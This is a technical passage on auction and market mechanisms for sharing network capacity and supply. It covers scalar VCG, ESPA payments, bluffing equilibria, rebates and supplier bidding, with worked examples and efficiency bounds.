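The α-proportional mechanism can guarantee almost all of the maximum welfare. If the manager may charge bidders different unit prices, an equilibrium can reach the full maximum while each bidder still submits only one number. The idea comes from the VCG mechanism.

### Paying for what the others lose

Under VCG, each bidder $i$ reports a complete valuation function $r_i$, which may be false. The manager chooses the division $x$ that maximises the sum of the reported valuations and charges bidder $i$

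$$m_i=\max_{y:\,y_i=0}\ \sum_{j\ne i}r_j(y_j)\;-\;\sum_{j\ne i}r_j(x_j).$$

The first term is what the others could have had if bidder $i$ had stayed away, and the second is what they have now. Bidder $i$'s payoff is therefore

$$\Big[v_i(x_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}r_j(x_j)\Big]-\text{a term that bidder } i \text{ cannot influence.}$$

If a bidder reports $v_i$ truthfully, the manager maximises the expression in brackets, and no false report can make it larger. This holds whatever the others report, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy.

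Suppose two users with valuations $2\sqrt x$ and $\sqrt x$ share a link of capacity 1. The best division gives them 0.8 and 0.2, where both have a marginal valuation of 1.118. User 2 would value the whole link at 1 but values its share at 0.447, so user 1 pays the difference, 0.553. By the same rule, user 2 pays 0.211. Per unit, user 1 pays 0.69 and user 2 pays 1.06.

Both users have to send the manager a curve. In this example one number from each would have been enough, because both valuations are multiples of $\sqrt x$ and the numbers 2 and 1 describe them completely. Real valuations don't come from such a simple family, but the manager can treat them as if they did.

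### One number in place of a curve

Johari and Tsitsiklis and Yang and Hajek independently proposed what this section calls the scalar VCG mechanism. The manager announces a family of increasing, strictly concave proxy valuations $V(x;\theta)$. Each bidder names a number $\theta_i$, and the manager runs VCG as if $V(\cdot\,;\theta_i)$ were the bidder's report. For any amount $x$ and any positive slope, some $\theta$ must give the proxy that slope at $x$. The families $\theta\sqrt x$ and $\theta\ln x$ both work for positive amounts. (Their slope at zero is infinite, so a bidder who wants nothing names zero.)

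Naming the true $\theta$ is still a dominant strategy for a bidder whose valuation belongs to the family. A bidder whose valuation is outside the family can match its slope only at a single amount, and the right amount depends on the other bids. So in general there is no dominant strategy, and the results concern Nash equilibria.

An efficient equilibrium always exists. Let $o$ be a division that maximises true welfare, with shadow price $\lambda$, and let each bidder choose $\theta_i$ so that the proxy's slope at $o_i$ equals the true marginal valuation $v_i'(o_i)$. At $o$, the proxy's slope is then $\lambda$ for every bidder who receives capacity and at most $\lambda$ for everyone else. These are the conditions for maximising the sum of the proxies, so the manager chooses $o$.

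Nobody gains by changing their number. Up to a constant, bidder $i$'s payoff is

$$v_i(x_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}V(x_j;\theta_j).$$

This is a concave function of the division, and its slopes at $o$ are the same as before because bidder $i$'s proxy and true valuation have equal slopes there. So $o$ maximises it over all feasible divisions, including every division bidder $i$ could cause by submitting a different number.

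In this equilibrium, bidders truthfully report their marginal valuations at the amounts they receive, but may misreport everything else. Truthful reports at those amounts are enough for an efficient outcome, for the same reason that a Kelly bid was enough for price takers.

### A payment with a logarithm

With the proxies $\theta\ln x$ and a capacity of 1, the manager shares the link in proportion to the numbers, as in the Kelly mechanism. Let $T$ be the sum of the others' numbers and $S=T+\theta_i$ the total. Without bidder $i$, each other bidder $j$ would get $\theta_j/T$ instead of $\theta_j/S$, so the VCG payment is

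$$m_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j\ln\frac{\theta_j}{T}-\sum_{j\ne i}\theta_j\ln\frac{\theta_j}{S}=T\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\theta_i}{T}\Big).$$

Differentiating the payoff $v_i(\theta_i/S)-m_i$ with respect to $\theta_i$ gives

$$\frac{T}{S^2}\,\big[v_i'(x_i)-S\big].$$

As bidder $i$ raises the bid $\theta_i$, $v_i'(x_i)$ cannot rise but the total of the bids, $S$, does, so the payoff has a single peak. When all bidders choose the bids that maximize their payoffs, $v_i'(x_i)=S$ for everyone who receives something, so these bidders have equal marginal valuations. Anyone who receives nothing has a marginal valuation of at most $S$. The division is therefore efficient, and $S$ equals the shadow price.

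Under the Kelly rule, an extra dollar buys bidder $i$ only $(1-x_i)/S$ units. Under the logarithmic rule, raising the bid by a dollar adds only $T/S=1-x_i$ dollars to the payment. This discount exactly offsets the reduction in what the bid buys, so every bidder faces the same marginal price, $S$ per unit.

For the users with valuations $2\sqrt x$ and $\sqrt x$, the bids are 0.894 and 0.224.

| | Kelly | Logarithmic rule |
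|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| Unit prices | 0.49 for both | 0.45 and 1.00 |
| Payoffs | 1.26 and 0.43 | 1.43 and 0.25 |
| Revenue | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Welfare, as a share of the maximum | 98% | 100% |

Welfare rises by about 2%, but user 2 loses more than 40% of their payoff. An earlier section used these valuations to represent two users who benefit equally from capacity but differ in wealth. Under that interpretation, the efficient rule charges the poorer user more than twice as much per unit as the richer one.

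The logarithmic rule belongs to a family that Maheswaran and Basar (2006), in *Efficient signal proportional allocation (ESPA) mechanisms*, called ESPA, and that Yang and Hajek found independently. Shares are proportional to the bids, and the payment is

$$m_i=T\int_0^{\theta_i}\frac{g(t+T)}{(t+T)^2}\,dt,$$

where $g$ is an increasing function chosen by the manager. The same calculation as before gives $v_i'(x_i)=g(S)$. The logarithmic rule has $g(S)=S$. With $g(S)=S^2$ the integral is trivial and the payment is $\theta_iT$, the bidder's own number times the sum of the others' numbers. Yang and Hajek (2006), in *Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*, also prove a converse. Under some regularity conditions, any mechanism that shares in proportion to the bids and always has a unique, efficient equilibrium must charge all bidders the same marginal price, as these rules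 do.

### Volume discounts and revenue

Everyone pays the same for the last unit but not for the earlier ones. Bidder $i$ pays the total value, according to the proxies, of the capacity that the others give up, and the others give up their least valuable units first. A large bidder displaces many of these low-value units, so it pays a lower average price. Yang and Hajek prove that under the ESPA rules with a marginal price $g(S)$, the bidder with the larger share always pays less per unit.

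The size of the discount depends on the proxies. An equilibrium fixes only the slope of each proxy at one amount, and the manager's choice of family determines the rest of the curve. Suppose the manager uses the proxies from the α-proportional mechanism, with slopes $\theta x^{-\alpha}$, but lets $\alpha$ be any positive number and charges VCG payments. For the same two users, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 for every $\alpha$, while the prices vary a great deal:

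| $\alpha$ | User 1's unit price | User 2's unit price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| 1 (logarithmic rule) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 (payment $\theta_iT$, after relabelling the bids) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\alpha=1/2$ the proxies are multiples of $\sqrt x$. The true valuations also have this form, so the prices are those of ordinary VCG. When $\alpha$ is close to zero the proxies are nearly straight lines, so every displaced unit costs about the shadow price and the discount disappears. At $\alpha=2$ the two users pay the same amount, 0.18, although one gets four times as much capacity.

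The revenue in the top row, $\lambda C$, is what price takers would pay, and an efficient mechanism cannot be relied on to raise more. Yang and Hajek consider mechanisms that let bidders withdraw for free and have an efficient equilibrium for every set of well-behaved valuations. However complicated the bids, every such mechanism has at least one efficient equilibrium in which no unit price is noticeably above $\lambda$. They add that if providing the resource costs between zero and $\lambda C$, some $\alpha$ raises exactly that amount. The manager would need to know the valuations to choose that $\alpha$.

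### Bluffing

Scalar VCG can also have very bad equilibria. Under the logarithmic rule, suppose user 1 has valuation $x$ and names 0, while user 2 has valuation $x/2$ and names 1. User 2 gets the whole link. User 1 has asked for nothing, so user 2's presence causes no loss to others as measured by the proxies, and user 2 pays nothing. If user 1 entered, the price would start at 1 per unit and rise with the amount received. Capacity is worth only 1 per unit to user 1, who therefore stays out. Neither user can gain by changing their number, and welfare is half of the maximum.

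If user 2 valued the link at 0.01 per unit instead, the same bids would still be an equilibrium, and welfare would be 1% of the maximum. Johari and Tsitsiklis call this a "bluff", because the winner declares such a high marginal valuation that everyone else concedes. A Kelly bidder who tried it would have to pay the bid, but here the winner pays nothing as long as the others concede.

Ordinary VCG also has such equilibria, but every bidder there has a truthful strategy that is best whatever the others do, which is a good reason to expect truthful bidding. Bidders in scalar VCG generally have no such strategy.

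To rule out bluffing, Johari and Tsitsiklis assume that at least two bidders have an infinite marginal valuation at zero. No rival's declaration can keep such bidders out, so they all receive capacity at every equilibrium. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 are two of them. Bidder 1 does best by choosing a number that makes their true marginal valuation equal to bidder 2's declared one, and bidder 2 does best by matching their true marginal valuation to bidder 1's declared one. The manager divides the capacity so that the two declared marginal valuations are equal. All four marginal valuations are therefore equal, so both bidders declare the truth at the amounts they receive. Every other bidder compares their true marginal valuation with these declarations and also ends up with the right amount. If only one bidder were active, no other bidder's choice would tie that bidder's declaration to the truth.

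The assumption holds for $2\sqrt x$ and $\sqrt x$ but fails for any linear valuation. Yang and Hajek show that when it fails, the ESPA rules still have one equilibrium that satisfies the efficiency conditions, but in every other equilibrium a single bidder gets the whole resource and pays nothing. Those other equilibria are efficient only if giving that bidder the whole resource maximizes the total value to all bidders.

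The ESPA rules are scalar VCG mechanisms, and the example above uses one of them. Caragiannis and colleagues nevertheless list a worst-case efficiency of 0 for scalar VCG and 1 for ESPA in their comparison of mechanisms. ESPA's efficiency of 1 requires either the assumption about marginal valuations or the virtual bid of $\varepsilon$ that Maheswaran and Basar also added to the Kelly rule.

The virtual bid works because it keeps $T$ from ever being zero, so an active bidder has to set the total of the bids equal to their own marginal valuation. User 2, who values capacity at 1/2, therefore cannot keep the total at 1 in equilibrium. But the incentive to lower it is tiny. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, user 2 gains only 0.002 by lowering the total from 1 to 1/2. Yang and Hajek instead use two virtual bidders, who bid strategically and have valuations proportional to $\varepsilon\ln x$. As $\varepsilon$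 shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the efficient one.

### One number for a whole network

The proof that an efficient equilibrium exists requires only a convex set of feasible allocations, so it also works for more than one link. Johari and Tsitsiklis use this to extend the result to general convex constraints, including networks where users can choose among several routes. Each user submits one number for the entire network, or one number per resource if their valuation depends on several resources separately.

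In the earlier network with 100 links, scalar VCG with logarithmic proxies can do better or worse than Kelly's one-payment rule. Each link has a local user who values capacity at 1 per unit, and a long-distance user who needs all the links values it at 10. Kelly's rule reached a welfare of 18.2 out of 100. Scalar VCG has one equilibrium in which every local user names 1, the long-distance user names 0, and welfare is 100. In another, the long-distance user names 1, the local users name 0, and welfare is 10. Each local user would have to pay at least 1 per unit to get any capacity, so none gains by naming a positive number.

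More competition again removes the bad equilibria. Roughly, there must be more active users than full links, so that the remaining users' declarations determine what each user's capacity is worth to the others. On two full links, one long-distance user and one local user per link are enough if all three receive capacity. For instance, the price of link 1 is the long-distance user's declared marginal valuation minus that of the local user on link 2. Johari and Tsitsiklis give a stronger condition that is easier to state, namely that every user has an infinite marginal valuation at zero and every link has at least two users who need only that link.

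### When bidders pay only for their own bid

A manager might prefer payments that don't depend on the other bids, so that bidders know in advance what they will owe. Unit prices can still differ if the shares are not proportional to the bids. Sanghavi and Hajek designed their rule for bidders who simply pay what they bid. With two bidders, the lower one receives

$$\frac{\text{lower bid}}{2\times\text{higher bid}}$$

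of the link, and the higher one receives the rest. Bids of 2 and 1 lead to shares of 3/4 and 1/4, compared with 2/3 and 1/3 under the Kelly rule.

If the valuations have slopes 1 and $\beta<1$, the low-value user breaks even on every extra dollar when the higher bid is $\beta/2$. The high-value user's best bid is $\beta/2$ when the lower bid is $\beta^2/2$. The equilibrium shares are then $1-\beta/2$ and $\beta/2$, and the efficiency ratio is

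$$1-\frac\beta2+\frac{\beta^2}2.$$

Its minimum, at $\beta=1/2$, is the 7/8 mentioned earlier, which is the best that any pay-your-bid rule can guarantee for two bidders (a price of anarchy of 8/7). In this worst case, the users pay 1/3 and 1/2 per unit, and the low-value user's payoff is zero.

For more bidders, let $w_{\max}$ be the highest bid and $b_i=w_i/w_{\max}$. In the form that Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017), in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users*, give, the rule is

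$$x_i=b_i\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-b_jt)\,dt.$$

Bids of 2, 1 and 1 give shares of about 58%, 21% and 21%. The guarantee is 0.8737 for three bidders and 0.8735 for four. Sanghavi and Hajek's computations suggest that it doesn't fall further with more bidders, unlike the Kelly guarantee.

Keeping proportional shares and charging a convex function $c(w_i)$ of each bidder's own number is less successful. As an earlier section noted, the Kelly mechanism has the best guarantee in this class, and the Nash condition shows why. With $W$ as the sum of the numbers and a capacity of 1, the condition is

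$$v_i'(x_i)(1-x_i)=W\,c'(w_i).$$

A convex charge has a slope $c'$ that rises with the bid, so it gives large bidders a further reason to hold back, on top of the factor $1-x_i$. With $c(w)=w^2$, the users with slopes 1 and 1/2 get 59% and 41% of the link, and the efficiency ratio drops from 0.833 to 0.793. The Kelly mechanism's constant $c'$ does the least harm to efficiency of any convex charge. Maheswaran and Basar, in *On Revenue Generation When Auctioning Network Resources*, find that linear charges are also optimal for revenue when the bidders are alike. For identical linear valuations, charging the square of the bid instead of the bid itself would halve the revenue.

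A concave charge would encourage large bidders instead, but then an equilibrium may not exist. The Tullock contest with fourth powers in the previous section is an example, since it amounts to proportional sharing with the charge $w^{1/4}$. Johari and Tsitsiklis note that Maheswaran and Basar assumed convexity largely to ensure that an equilibrium exists.

### Returning the money

Some managers don't want revenue. For example, a parent organisation that divides funds among its departments would like to learn where the money is most useful without taking any back in payments. Thirumulanathan, Vinay and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids*, design rebates for this purpose. The manager can pay bidder $i$ any amount that depends only on the other bids without changing bidder $i$'s incentives, because bidder $i$ cannot influence that amount.

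For every set of bids, the manager must not pay out more in rebates than the mechanism collects, and no bidder may end up worse off than by not taking part. Each rebate is restricted to a linear function of the other bids, ranked by size, with coefficients chosen to keep the worst-case surplus small. Choosing them is a convex optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each set of bids, which can be solved approximately by sampling. In the reported simulations, the rebates return a large part of the revenue.

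The aim is an almost balanced budget because a theorem of Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont rules out exact balance for mechanisms with truthful dominant strategies, if the set of possible valuations is rich enough. Some known designs balance the budget exactly at an efficient Nash equilibrium, but in these each bidder submits two or four numbers.

A family of proxies with one parameter need not be rich enough for the theorem to apply, and one of the rules above can in fact be balanced exactly. If each bidder pays $\theta_iT$, the revenue is twice the sum of the products $\theta_j\theta_k$ over all pairs of bidders. With three bidders, pay each one twice the product of the other two bids. The rebates then add up to the revenue for any bids at all. With $n\ge3$ bidders, the rebate is $2/(n-2)$ times the sum of the products over all pairs of the others. Since rebates are never negative and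 a bid of zero costs nothing, nobody loses by taking part. (Thirumulanathan and colleagues require proxies that equal zero at zero, and this rule's proxies, $-\theta^2/x$, do not.)

The drawback is that the rebates can go to a bidder who receives none of the resource. On the link of capacity 4 with marginal valuations $10-2x$, $8-2x$ and 3, users 1 and 2 would each pay about 4.7, and user 3 would receive all 9.4 without using the link. Such rebates attract people who have no use for the resource. They also reward a bidder for registering a second name and bidding nothing under it.

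### Is it worth giving up the single price?

Caragiannis and colleagues object to the ESPA rules mainly because the payments are complicated and the unit prices differ. The first objection isn't very strong, because a payment of $\theta_iT$ is no harder to compute than a Kelly share, and the manager needs only the bidder's own number and the total. It is probably harder to explain to bidders why they should pay that amount.

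Different unit prices are a more serious problem. Caragiannis and colleagues consider a fixed unit price crucial for fairness and for regulators. Volume discounts also encourage bidders to combine. With bids of 2, 1 and 1, the logarithmic rule charges the two smaller bidders 0.86 each. If they submitted a single bid of 2, they would pay a total of 1.39 instead of 1.73 for the same capacity. Under the Kelly rule and the α-proportional rules, combining these bids would save nothing.

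A mechanism with a single price can be fully efficient if some bidders submit more than one number. In one that Yang and Hajek describe, every bidder names a number that determines their proportional share, and two of them also suggest a price. Everyone pays the higher suggestion per unit. If one suggestion were higher, the bidder who made it would gain by lowering it, so the two are equal at equilibrium. Neither of these two bidders can then lower the price alone, and everyone chooses their share as a price taker would. For strictly concave valuations with infinite marginal valuations at zero, every equilibrium is efficient. The claim by Caragiannis and colleagues that theirs is the first mechanism to achieve arbitrarily high efficiency with a fixed unit price is therefore true only if every bidder is limited to one number. Yang and Hajek's mechanism has a practical weakness. The two price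 setters never gain by raising the price, even when it is too low to balance supply and demand, so it is hard to see how bidding would reach the equilibrium from below.

On a single link, the case for different unit prices looks weaker than it did in 2009, when the best known guarantee with one price and one number per bidder was 3/4. The α-proportional mechanism with $\alpha=1/4$ guarantees 8/9 and doesn't reward bluffing, because a lone bidder pays their full bid. Scalar VCG can achieve full efficiency, but only if there is enough competition to prevent bluffs. Bidders must also be able to afford what they are willing to pay, since Caragiannis and Voudouris prove that no mechanism of this kind is fully efficient for bidders with limited budgets.

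Scalar VCG has a clearer advantage in networks. Users can reach an efficient equilibrium by submitting one number for a whole route, whereas the Kelly mechanism needs a separate bid at every link to guarantee three quarters of the maximum total utility.

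## Supply that varies with price, and competing suppliers

All the mechanisms up to this point divide a fixed capacity. Often the manager can supply more at a higher cost. A power company can start another generator, and a network link can carry more traffic if its users put up with longer queues. Let $K(f)$ be the cost of supplying $f$ units in total, and let $c(f)=K'(f)$ be the marginal cost, which is the cost per unit of supplying a little more. The manager now wants to maximise the surplus,

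$$\sum_i v_i(x_i)-K(f), \qquad f=\sum_i x_i.$$

At the best allocation, everyone who receives something has a marginal valuation equal to $c(f)$.

### Bidding payments when supply is elastic

In 2005, Johari and Tsitsiklis, together with Shie Mannor, analysed an extension of Kelly's rule to this setting. Each user still names a payment $w_i$. The manager charges the marginal cost and supplies exactly as much as the bids pay for at that price:

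$$\sum_i w_i=f\,c(f), \qquad p=c(f), \qquad x_i=\frac{w_i}{p}.$$

If $c(f)=f$ and the bids total 4 dollars, the manager supplies 2 units at a price of 2. If the bids double to 8 dollars, both supply and price rise to about 2.83.

Price takers again reach the optimum, because the price is the marginal cost. A price-anticipating bidder moves the price less than on a link of fixed capacity, because supply also responds. Let $\varepsilon=f\,c'(f)/c(f)$ be the percentage by which marginal cost rises when supply rises by 1%. If the bids rise by 1% in total, the price rises by only $\beta=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ per cent. An extra dollar therefore buys $(1-\beta x_i/f)/p$ units, and the Nash condition is

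$$v_i'(x_i)\left(1-\beta\,\frac{x_i}{f}\right)=p \quad\text{if } x_i>0.$$

With a fixed capacity $\beta$ is 1, which gives the Kelly condition. With $c(f)=f$ it is 1/2.

Elastic supply also prevents a lone bidder from getting the whole resource for a tiny bid. The 2005 paper assumes that $c$ is convex and strictly increasing and that $c(0)=0$, so a tiny bid buys only a tiny amount. A single user with valuation $x$ facing $c(f)=f$ gets $\sqrt w$ units for a bid of $w$. The best bid is 1/4, which buys half a unit. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium always exists without rate requests, even in networks where users bid separately at each link. The equilibrium is unique on a single link if $c$ is differentiable and $\varepsilon$ never falls as supply rises.

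### Why the loss can exceed a quarter

The equilibrium surplus is at least $4\sqrt2-5\approx0.657$ of the maximum, so strategic bidding reduces surplus by at most about 34%. The theorem requires concave valuations with $v_i(0)\ge0$, and the bound would fail with any larger constant. The same guarantee holds for networks with separate bids.

In the worst case, marginal cost rises in a straight line from 0 to $2-\sqrt2\approx0.586$ at one unit, then almost vertically. One large user's utility has slope 1, and many very small users have utilities with slopes just above 0.586. Since supply can hardly grow beyond one unit, the users behave as they would under the Kelly rule on a link of capacity 1. The large user gets 0.414 of the link and the small users share the rest.

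| | Equilibrium | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Total supplied | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of valuations | 0.757 | 1 |
| Cost of supply | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Surplus | 0.464 | 0.707 |

Giving capacity to the wrong users wastes 0.243, slightly less than the 0.25 wasted in the worst case for a fixed capacity. But the available surplus is now 0.707 instead of 1, so the ratio is lower, as in the earlier example of the user with rented equipment.

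If the marginal cost at the bend is $a$ instead of 0.586, the equilibrium valuations add up to $a+(1-a)^2$ and the cost is $a/2$. The ratio is

$$\frac{a/2+(1-a)^2}{1-a/2}=2u+\frac4u-5, \qquad u=2-a,$$

which is smallest at $u=\sqrt2$, where it equals $4\sqrt2-5$.

The premise $c(0)=0$ matters because, together with convexity, it keeps the cost of supply to at most half of what the users pay. Suppose instead that marginal cost is nearly constant at $a$ up to one unit and then climbs steeply. The cost is then about $a$, the equilibrium surplus is $(1-a)^2$ and the maximum surplus is $1-a$. The ratio of equilibrium to maximum surplus is therefore $1-a$, which approaches zero as $a$ approaches 1.

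Without the sudden bend, the loss is close to the fixed-capacity figure. If marginal cost is proportional to supply, the worst ratio is $20/27\approx0.741$. This ratio is attained with $c(f)=2f/3$, when the large user gets 2/3 of a unit and a crowd with slope 2/3 gets 1/3. The users also buy too little, 1 unit in total when the optimum is 1.5. For marginal costs proportional to $f^B$, the worst ratio rises towards 3/4 as $B$ grows and the cost curve approaches that of a free link with a hard limit.

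### Requesting quantities instead

Users could also name the amounts they want and pay the marginal cost for each unit. Economists call this kind of game Cournot competition and usually apply it to firms choosing how much to produce. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) applies it to network users.

A user who requests $x_i$ pays $x_i\,c(f)$, and so stops where

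$$v_i'(x_i)=c(f)+c'(f)\,x_i=p\left(1+\varepsilon\,\frac{x_i}{f}\right).$$

Users hold back more when they choose quantities than when they bid payments, because their rivals' quantities don't shrink as the price rises, as they would if the rivals had fixed their payments. With $c(f)=f$, a user who takes half the supply stops when another unit is worth 1.5 times the price, compared with 1.33 times when users bid payments.

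If the marginal cost is affine, $c(f)=af+b$ with $a>0$ and $b\ge0$, the equilibrium achieves at least two thirds of the maximum surplus. The bound is tight for every such function. With $c(f)=f$, the worst case has one large user whose utility has slope 1 and a crowd of small users whose utilities have slope 2/3. The large user gets 1/3 of a unit and the crowd gets 1/3 in total, for a surplus of 1/3. Giving one unit to the large user and nothing to the crowd would yield the maximum surplus of 1/2.

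Two thirds is slightly worse than the 20/27 that bidding guarantees when marginal cost is proportional to supply. But requesting rates has an advantage in networks, because each user requests one rate per route instead of bidding separately at every link, and needs to know only the total price along the route. The guarantee of two thirds still holds there.

### When marginal cost is not affine

With a kinked marginal cost, quantity requests can lose almost everything. Suppose the first unit of supply is free, after which marginal cost rises by 100 for each further unit. User 1 values capacity at 1 per unit and user 2 at 0.01. If user 1 requests 0.01 and user 2 requests 0.99, neither wants to change. User 1 could ask for slightly more, but the price would then rise at a rate of 100 on the 0.01 units they already have, which cancels the gain. User 2 has no reason to ask for less, because the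 capacity is free. The surplus is about 2% of the maximum. (If the same two users bid payments, user 1 would get about 99% of the capacity.)

This equilibrium depends on the kink, because user 1 faces the steeper slope when asking for more, while user 2 faces the flatter slope when asking for less. If the marginal cost is differentiable, both users face the same slope $c'(f)$, and the Nash condition gives more capacity to the user with the higher marginal valuation.

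Tobias Harks and Konstantin Miller used this to obtain a guarantee for any convex, differentiable marginal cost. The preprint, *The Impact of Marginal Cost Pricing in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Miller, 2008), proves that with $m$ users, equilibrium surplus is at least $2/(2m+1)$ of the maximum. The guarantee is 40% for two users and less than 10% for ten. The abstract of *Efficiency and stability of Nash equilibria in resource allocation games* (Harks and Miller, 2009) describes $2/(2m+1)$ as a "bounded efficiency loss", but it is the guaranteed fraction of the maximum surplus.

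Harks and Miller conjecture that this bound is tight, but for two or more users on a single link it can be improved. As usual, linear valuations are the worst case. Choose units so that total supply at equilibrium is 1 and the highest slope is 1, and let $x_1$ be the amount that the user with that slope gets. The Nash condition makes each active user's slope $p+c'x_i$, so $c'=(1-p)/x_1$. With $K$ for the cost of the one unit, the equilibrium surplus is

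$$p-K+(1-p)\,\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{x_1}.$$

Since marginal cost is convex, it rises beyond one unit at a rate of at least $c'$, so the maximum surplus is at most $1-K+\tfrac12(1-p)x_1$. The cost $K$ is at most $p$, and the ratio is lowest when $K=p$. This gives

$$\text{efficiency ratio}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{x_1+\tfrac12x_1^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at least 0.605 for two users and at least about 0.17 for 100 users, whereas $2/(2m+1)$ gives 0.4 and 0.01. The guarantee still shrinks as users join, but roughly as $2/\sqrt m$. Harks and Miller's worst example has a ratio of $2/(1+\sqrt m)$, or 0.18 for 100 users, which is close to the guarantee. The link-by-link argument from the section on networks extends the guarantee to networks.

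Large losses require users with very different valuations. If all $m$ users have the same valuation and the same choice of routes, Harks and Miller prove that at least $2m/(2m+1)$ of the surplus survives. They also show that for polynomial marginal costs of degree at most $d$, with no negative coefficients, there is a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of users and falls roughly as $1/\sqrt d$. (Their exact formula gives 0.686 for $d=1$, which can't be right, since the bound of 2/3 for affine costs is tight.)

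### Suppliers who compete to meet a fixed demand

In the reverse market, buyers need a fixed amount $D$ whatever the price, as electricity consumers roughly do in the short run, and $N$ firms compete to produce it. Firm $n$ produces $s_n$ units at a cost $K_n(s_n)$, where $K_n$ is convex and strictly increasing, with $K_n(0) = 0$. The manager wants to minimize the total cost.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Parameterized Supply Function Bidding*, let each firm name one number $w_n\ge0$, which selects the supply curve

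$$S(p,w_n)=D-\frac{w_n}{p}.$$

The supplies add up to $D$ only at the price $p=\sum_n w_n/((N-1)D)$. A firm that supplied all of $D$ would earn $pD$ at this price. Firm $n$ earns $pD-w_n$, so $w_n$ is the revenue it is willing to give up to produce less.

This is nearly a Kelly mechanism for relief from having to produce. Each firm starts out responsible for the whole of $D$, and the manager shares out $(N-1)D$ units of relief in proportion to the bids. When a firm raises $w_n$ by a dollar, the price also rises, and the firm gets $1/(N-1)$ of that dollar back through $pD$. Setting the derivative of its profit to zero gives

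$$-\frac{N-2}{N-1}+\frac{K_n'(s_n)}{p}\cdot\frac{(N-2)D+s_n}{(N-1)D}=0,$$

which simplifies to

$$K_n'(s_n)\left(1+\frac{s_n}{(N-2)D}\right)=p$$

for a firm that produces some but not all of the supply. A price-taking firm would produce until its marginal cost reached the price. A strategic firm stops earlier, and the more it produces the earlier it stops.

Suppose three firms compete to supply one unit, with constant marginal costs of 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The first produces about 0.71 and the others 0.14 each, at a price of 1.71. The total cost is 1.14, which is 14% higher than if the first firm produced everything.

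The bound on the excess cost has a short proof. Let $\hat K_n$ be the modified cost whose slope is the left-hand side of the Nash condition. The equilibrium minimises the sum of the modified costs. The factor in brackets lies between 1 and $1+1/(N-2)$, so $\hat K_n$ is at least $K_n$ and at most $1+1/(N-2)$ times $K_n$. If $s_n^*$ is the cheapest way to divide the production, then

$$\sum_n K_n(s_n)\le\sum_n\hat K_n(s_n)\le\sum_n\hat K_n(s_n^*)\le\left(1+\frac1{N-2}\right)\sum_n K_n(s_n^*).$$

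Unlike the similar chain for the Kelly mechanism, this one gives the exact worst case.

| Number of firms | Largest possible excess cost |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 12.5% |
| 102 | 1% |

Suppose one of three firms can produce 99% of the demand almost for free and the last 1% at a marginal cost of 1, while its two rivals have marginal costs of 1.98. The first firm leaves the last 1% to its rivals to keep the price up. Nearly all of the total cost comes from that 1%, so the total cost is about double what it would be if the first firm produced everything.

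The efficiency loss disappears as more firms join, even if one of them remains dominant, which isn't true of buyers under the Kelly rule. Johari and Tsitsiklis attribute this difference to the amount of relief available. No firm needs more than $D$ of the $(N-1)D$ units of relief, so each receives at most a fraction $1/(N-1)$ of the total.

If at least two firms produce, the equilibrium price is also at most $1+1/(N-2)$ times the competitive price. The cost bound still holds if demand is random and becomes known only after the bidding. The benchmark is then the cost of the best shares that a manager could fix in advance.

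### Why two firms are not enough

With two firms, the price is $p=(w_1+w_2)/D$ and firm 1's revenue is $pD-w_1=w_2$, so each firm's revenue equals the number the other named. A firm that raises its own number produces less without losing revenue, so both keep raising their numbers and there is no equilibrium.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that no supply-curve mechanism in a certain class gives any guarantee for two firms, and that theirs has the best guarantee in the class for three or more. As in their theorem about demand functions, the class requires each firm's payoff to be concave in the number it submits, and better mechanisms exist outside the class. One uses the curves $D-\theta/p^2$. If two firms both produce under this mechanism, each stops when its marginal cost is half the price. Their marginal costs are then equal, so the total production cost is as low as possible, although buyers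 pay twice the marginal cost. For three firms, the same derivation as before shows that these curves lower the largest possible excess cost from 100% to 33%.

### Suppliers' own capacity limits

A real generator has a maximum output, but a firm cannot declare it with the curves $D-w_n/p$. This does no harm at equilibrium, because the theorem allows costs that rise arbitrarily steeply near a firm's capacity, and a firm with such costs will choose a $w_n$ that keeps its output below the limit. But if its rivals bid more than it expected, the manager may order it to produce more than it can.

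Letting firms declare capacities would cause a worse problem. Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that firms could declare capacities that add up to exactly $D$ and submit supply curves that approach those capacities only at enormous prices. The manager would need every unit and would have to pay those prices. Johari and Tsitsiklis cite the economist Paul Joskow for evidence that generators behaved this way in the California electricity crisis of 2000.

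A firm's supply can also be negative. If three firms name 8, 1 and 1 and $D=1$, the price is 5 and the first firm's supply is $-0.6$. It has to buy 0.6 units for 3 dollars, and the other two produce 1.6 units between them. This cannot happen at equilibrium, but the possibility might well deter firms from taking part. The manager could cap what a firm has to pay then without changing the equilibria, but somebody would have to cover the shortfall and deal with the extra output. Using supply curves that are never negative would not solve the problem if payoffs must also be concave. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that any equilibrium would then remain one whatever the firms' costs were, so production could end up with the most expensive firms.

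### Buyers and suppliers together

The two kinds of bidding fit together in one market. Kuleshov and Vetta (2010), in *On the Efficiency of Markets with Two-Sided Proportional Allocation Mechanisms*, study a design by Sebastian Neumayer in which buyers submit Kelly demand curves $w/p$ and each of $R$ suppliers submits a supply curve $1-w/p$. A supplier can therefore produce at most one unit. The price that balances the market is the sum of all the bids, from both sides, divided by $R$. Buyers and suppliers who are active, and not at their limits, then satisfy

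$$v_i'(x_i)\left(1-\frac{x_i}{R}\right)=p, \qquad K_r'(s_r)\left(1+\frac{s_r}{R-1}\right)=p.$$

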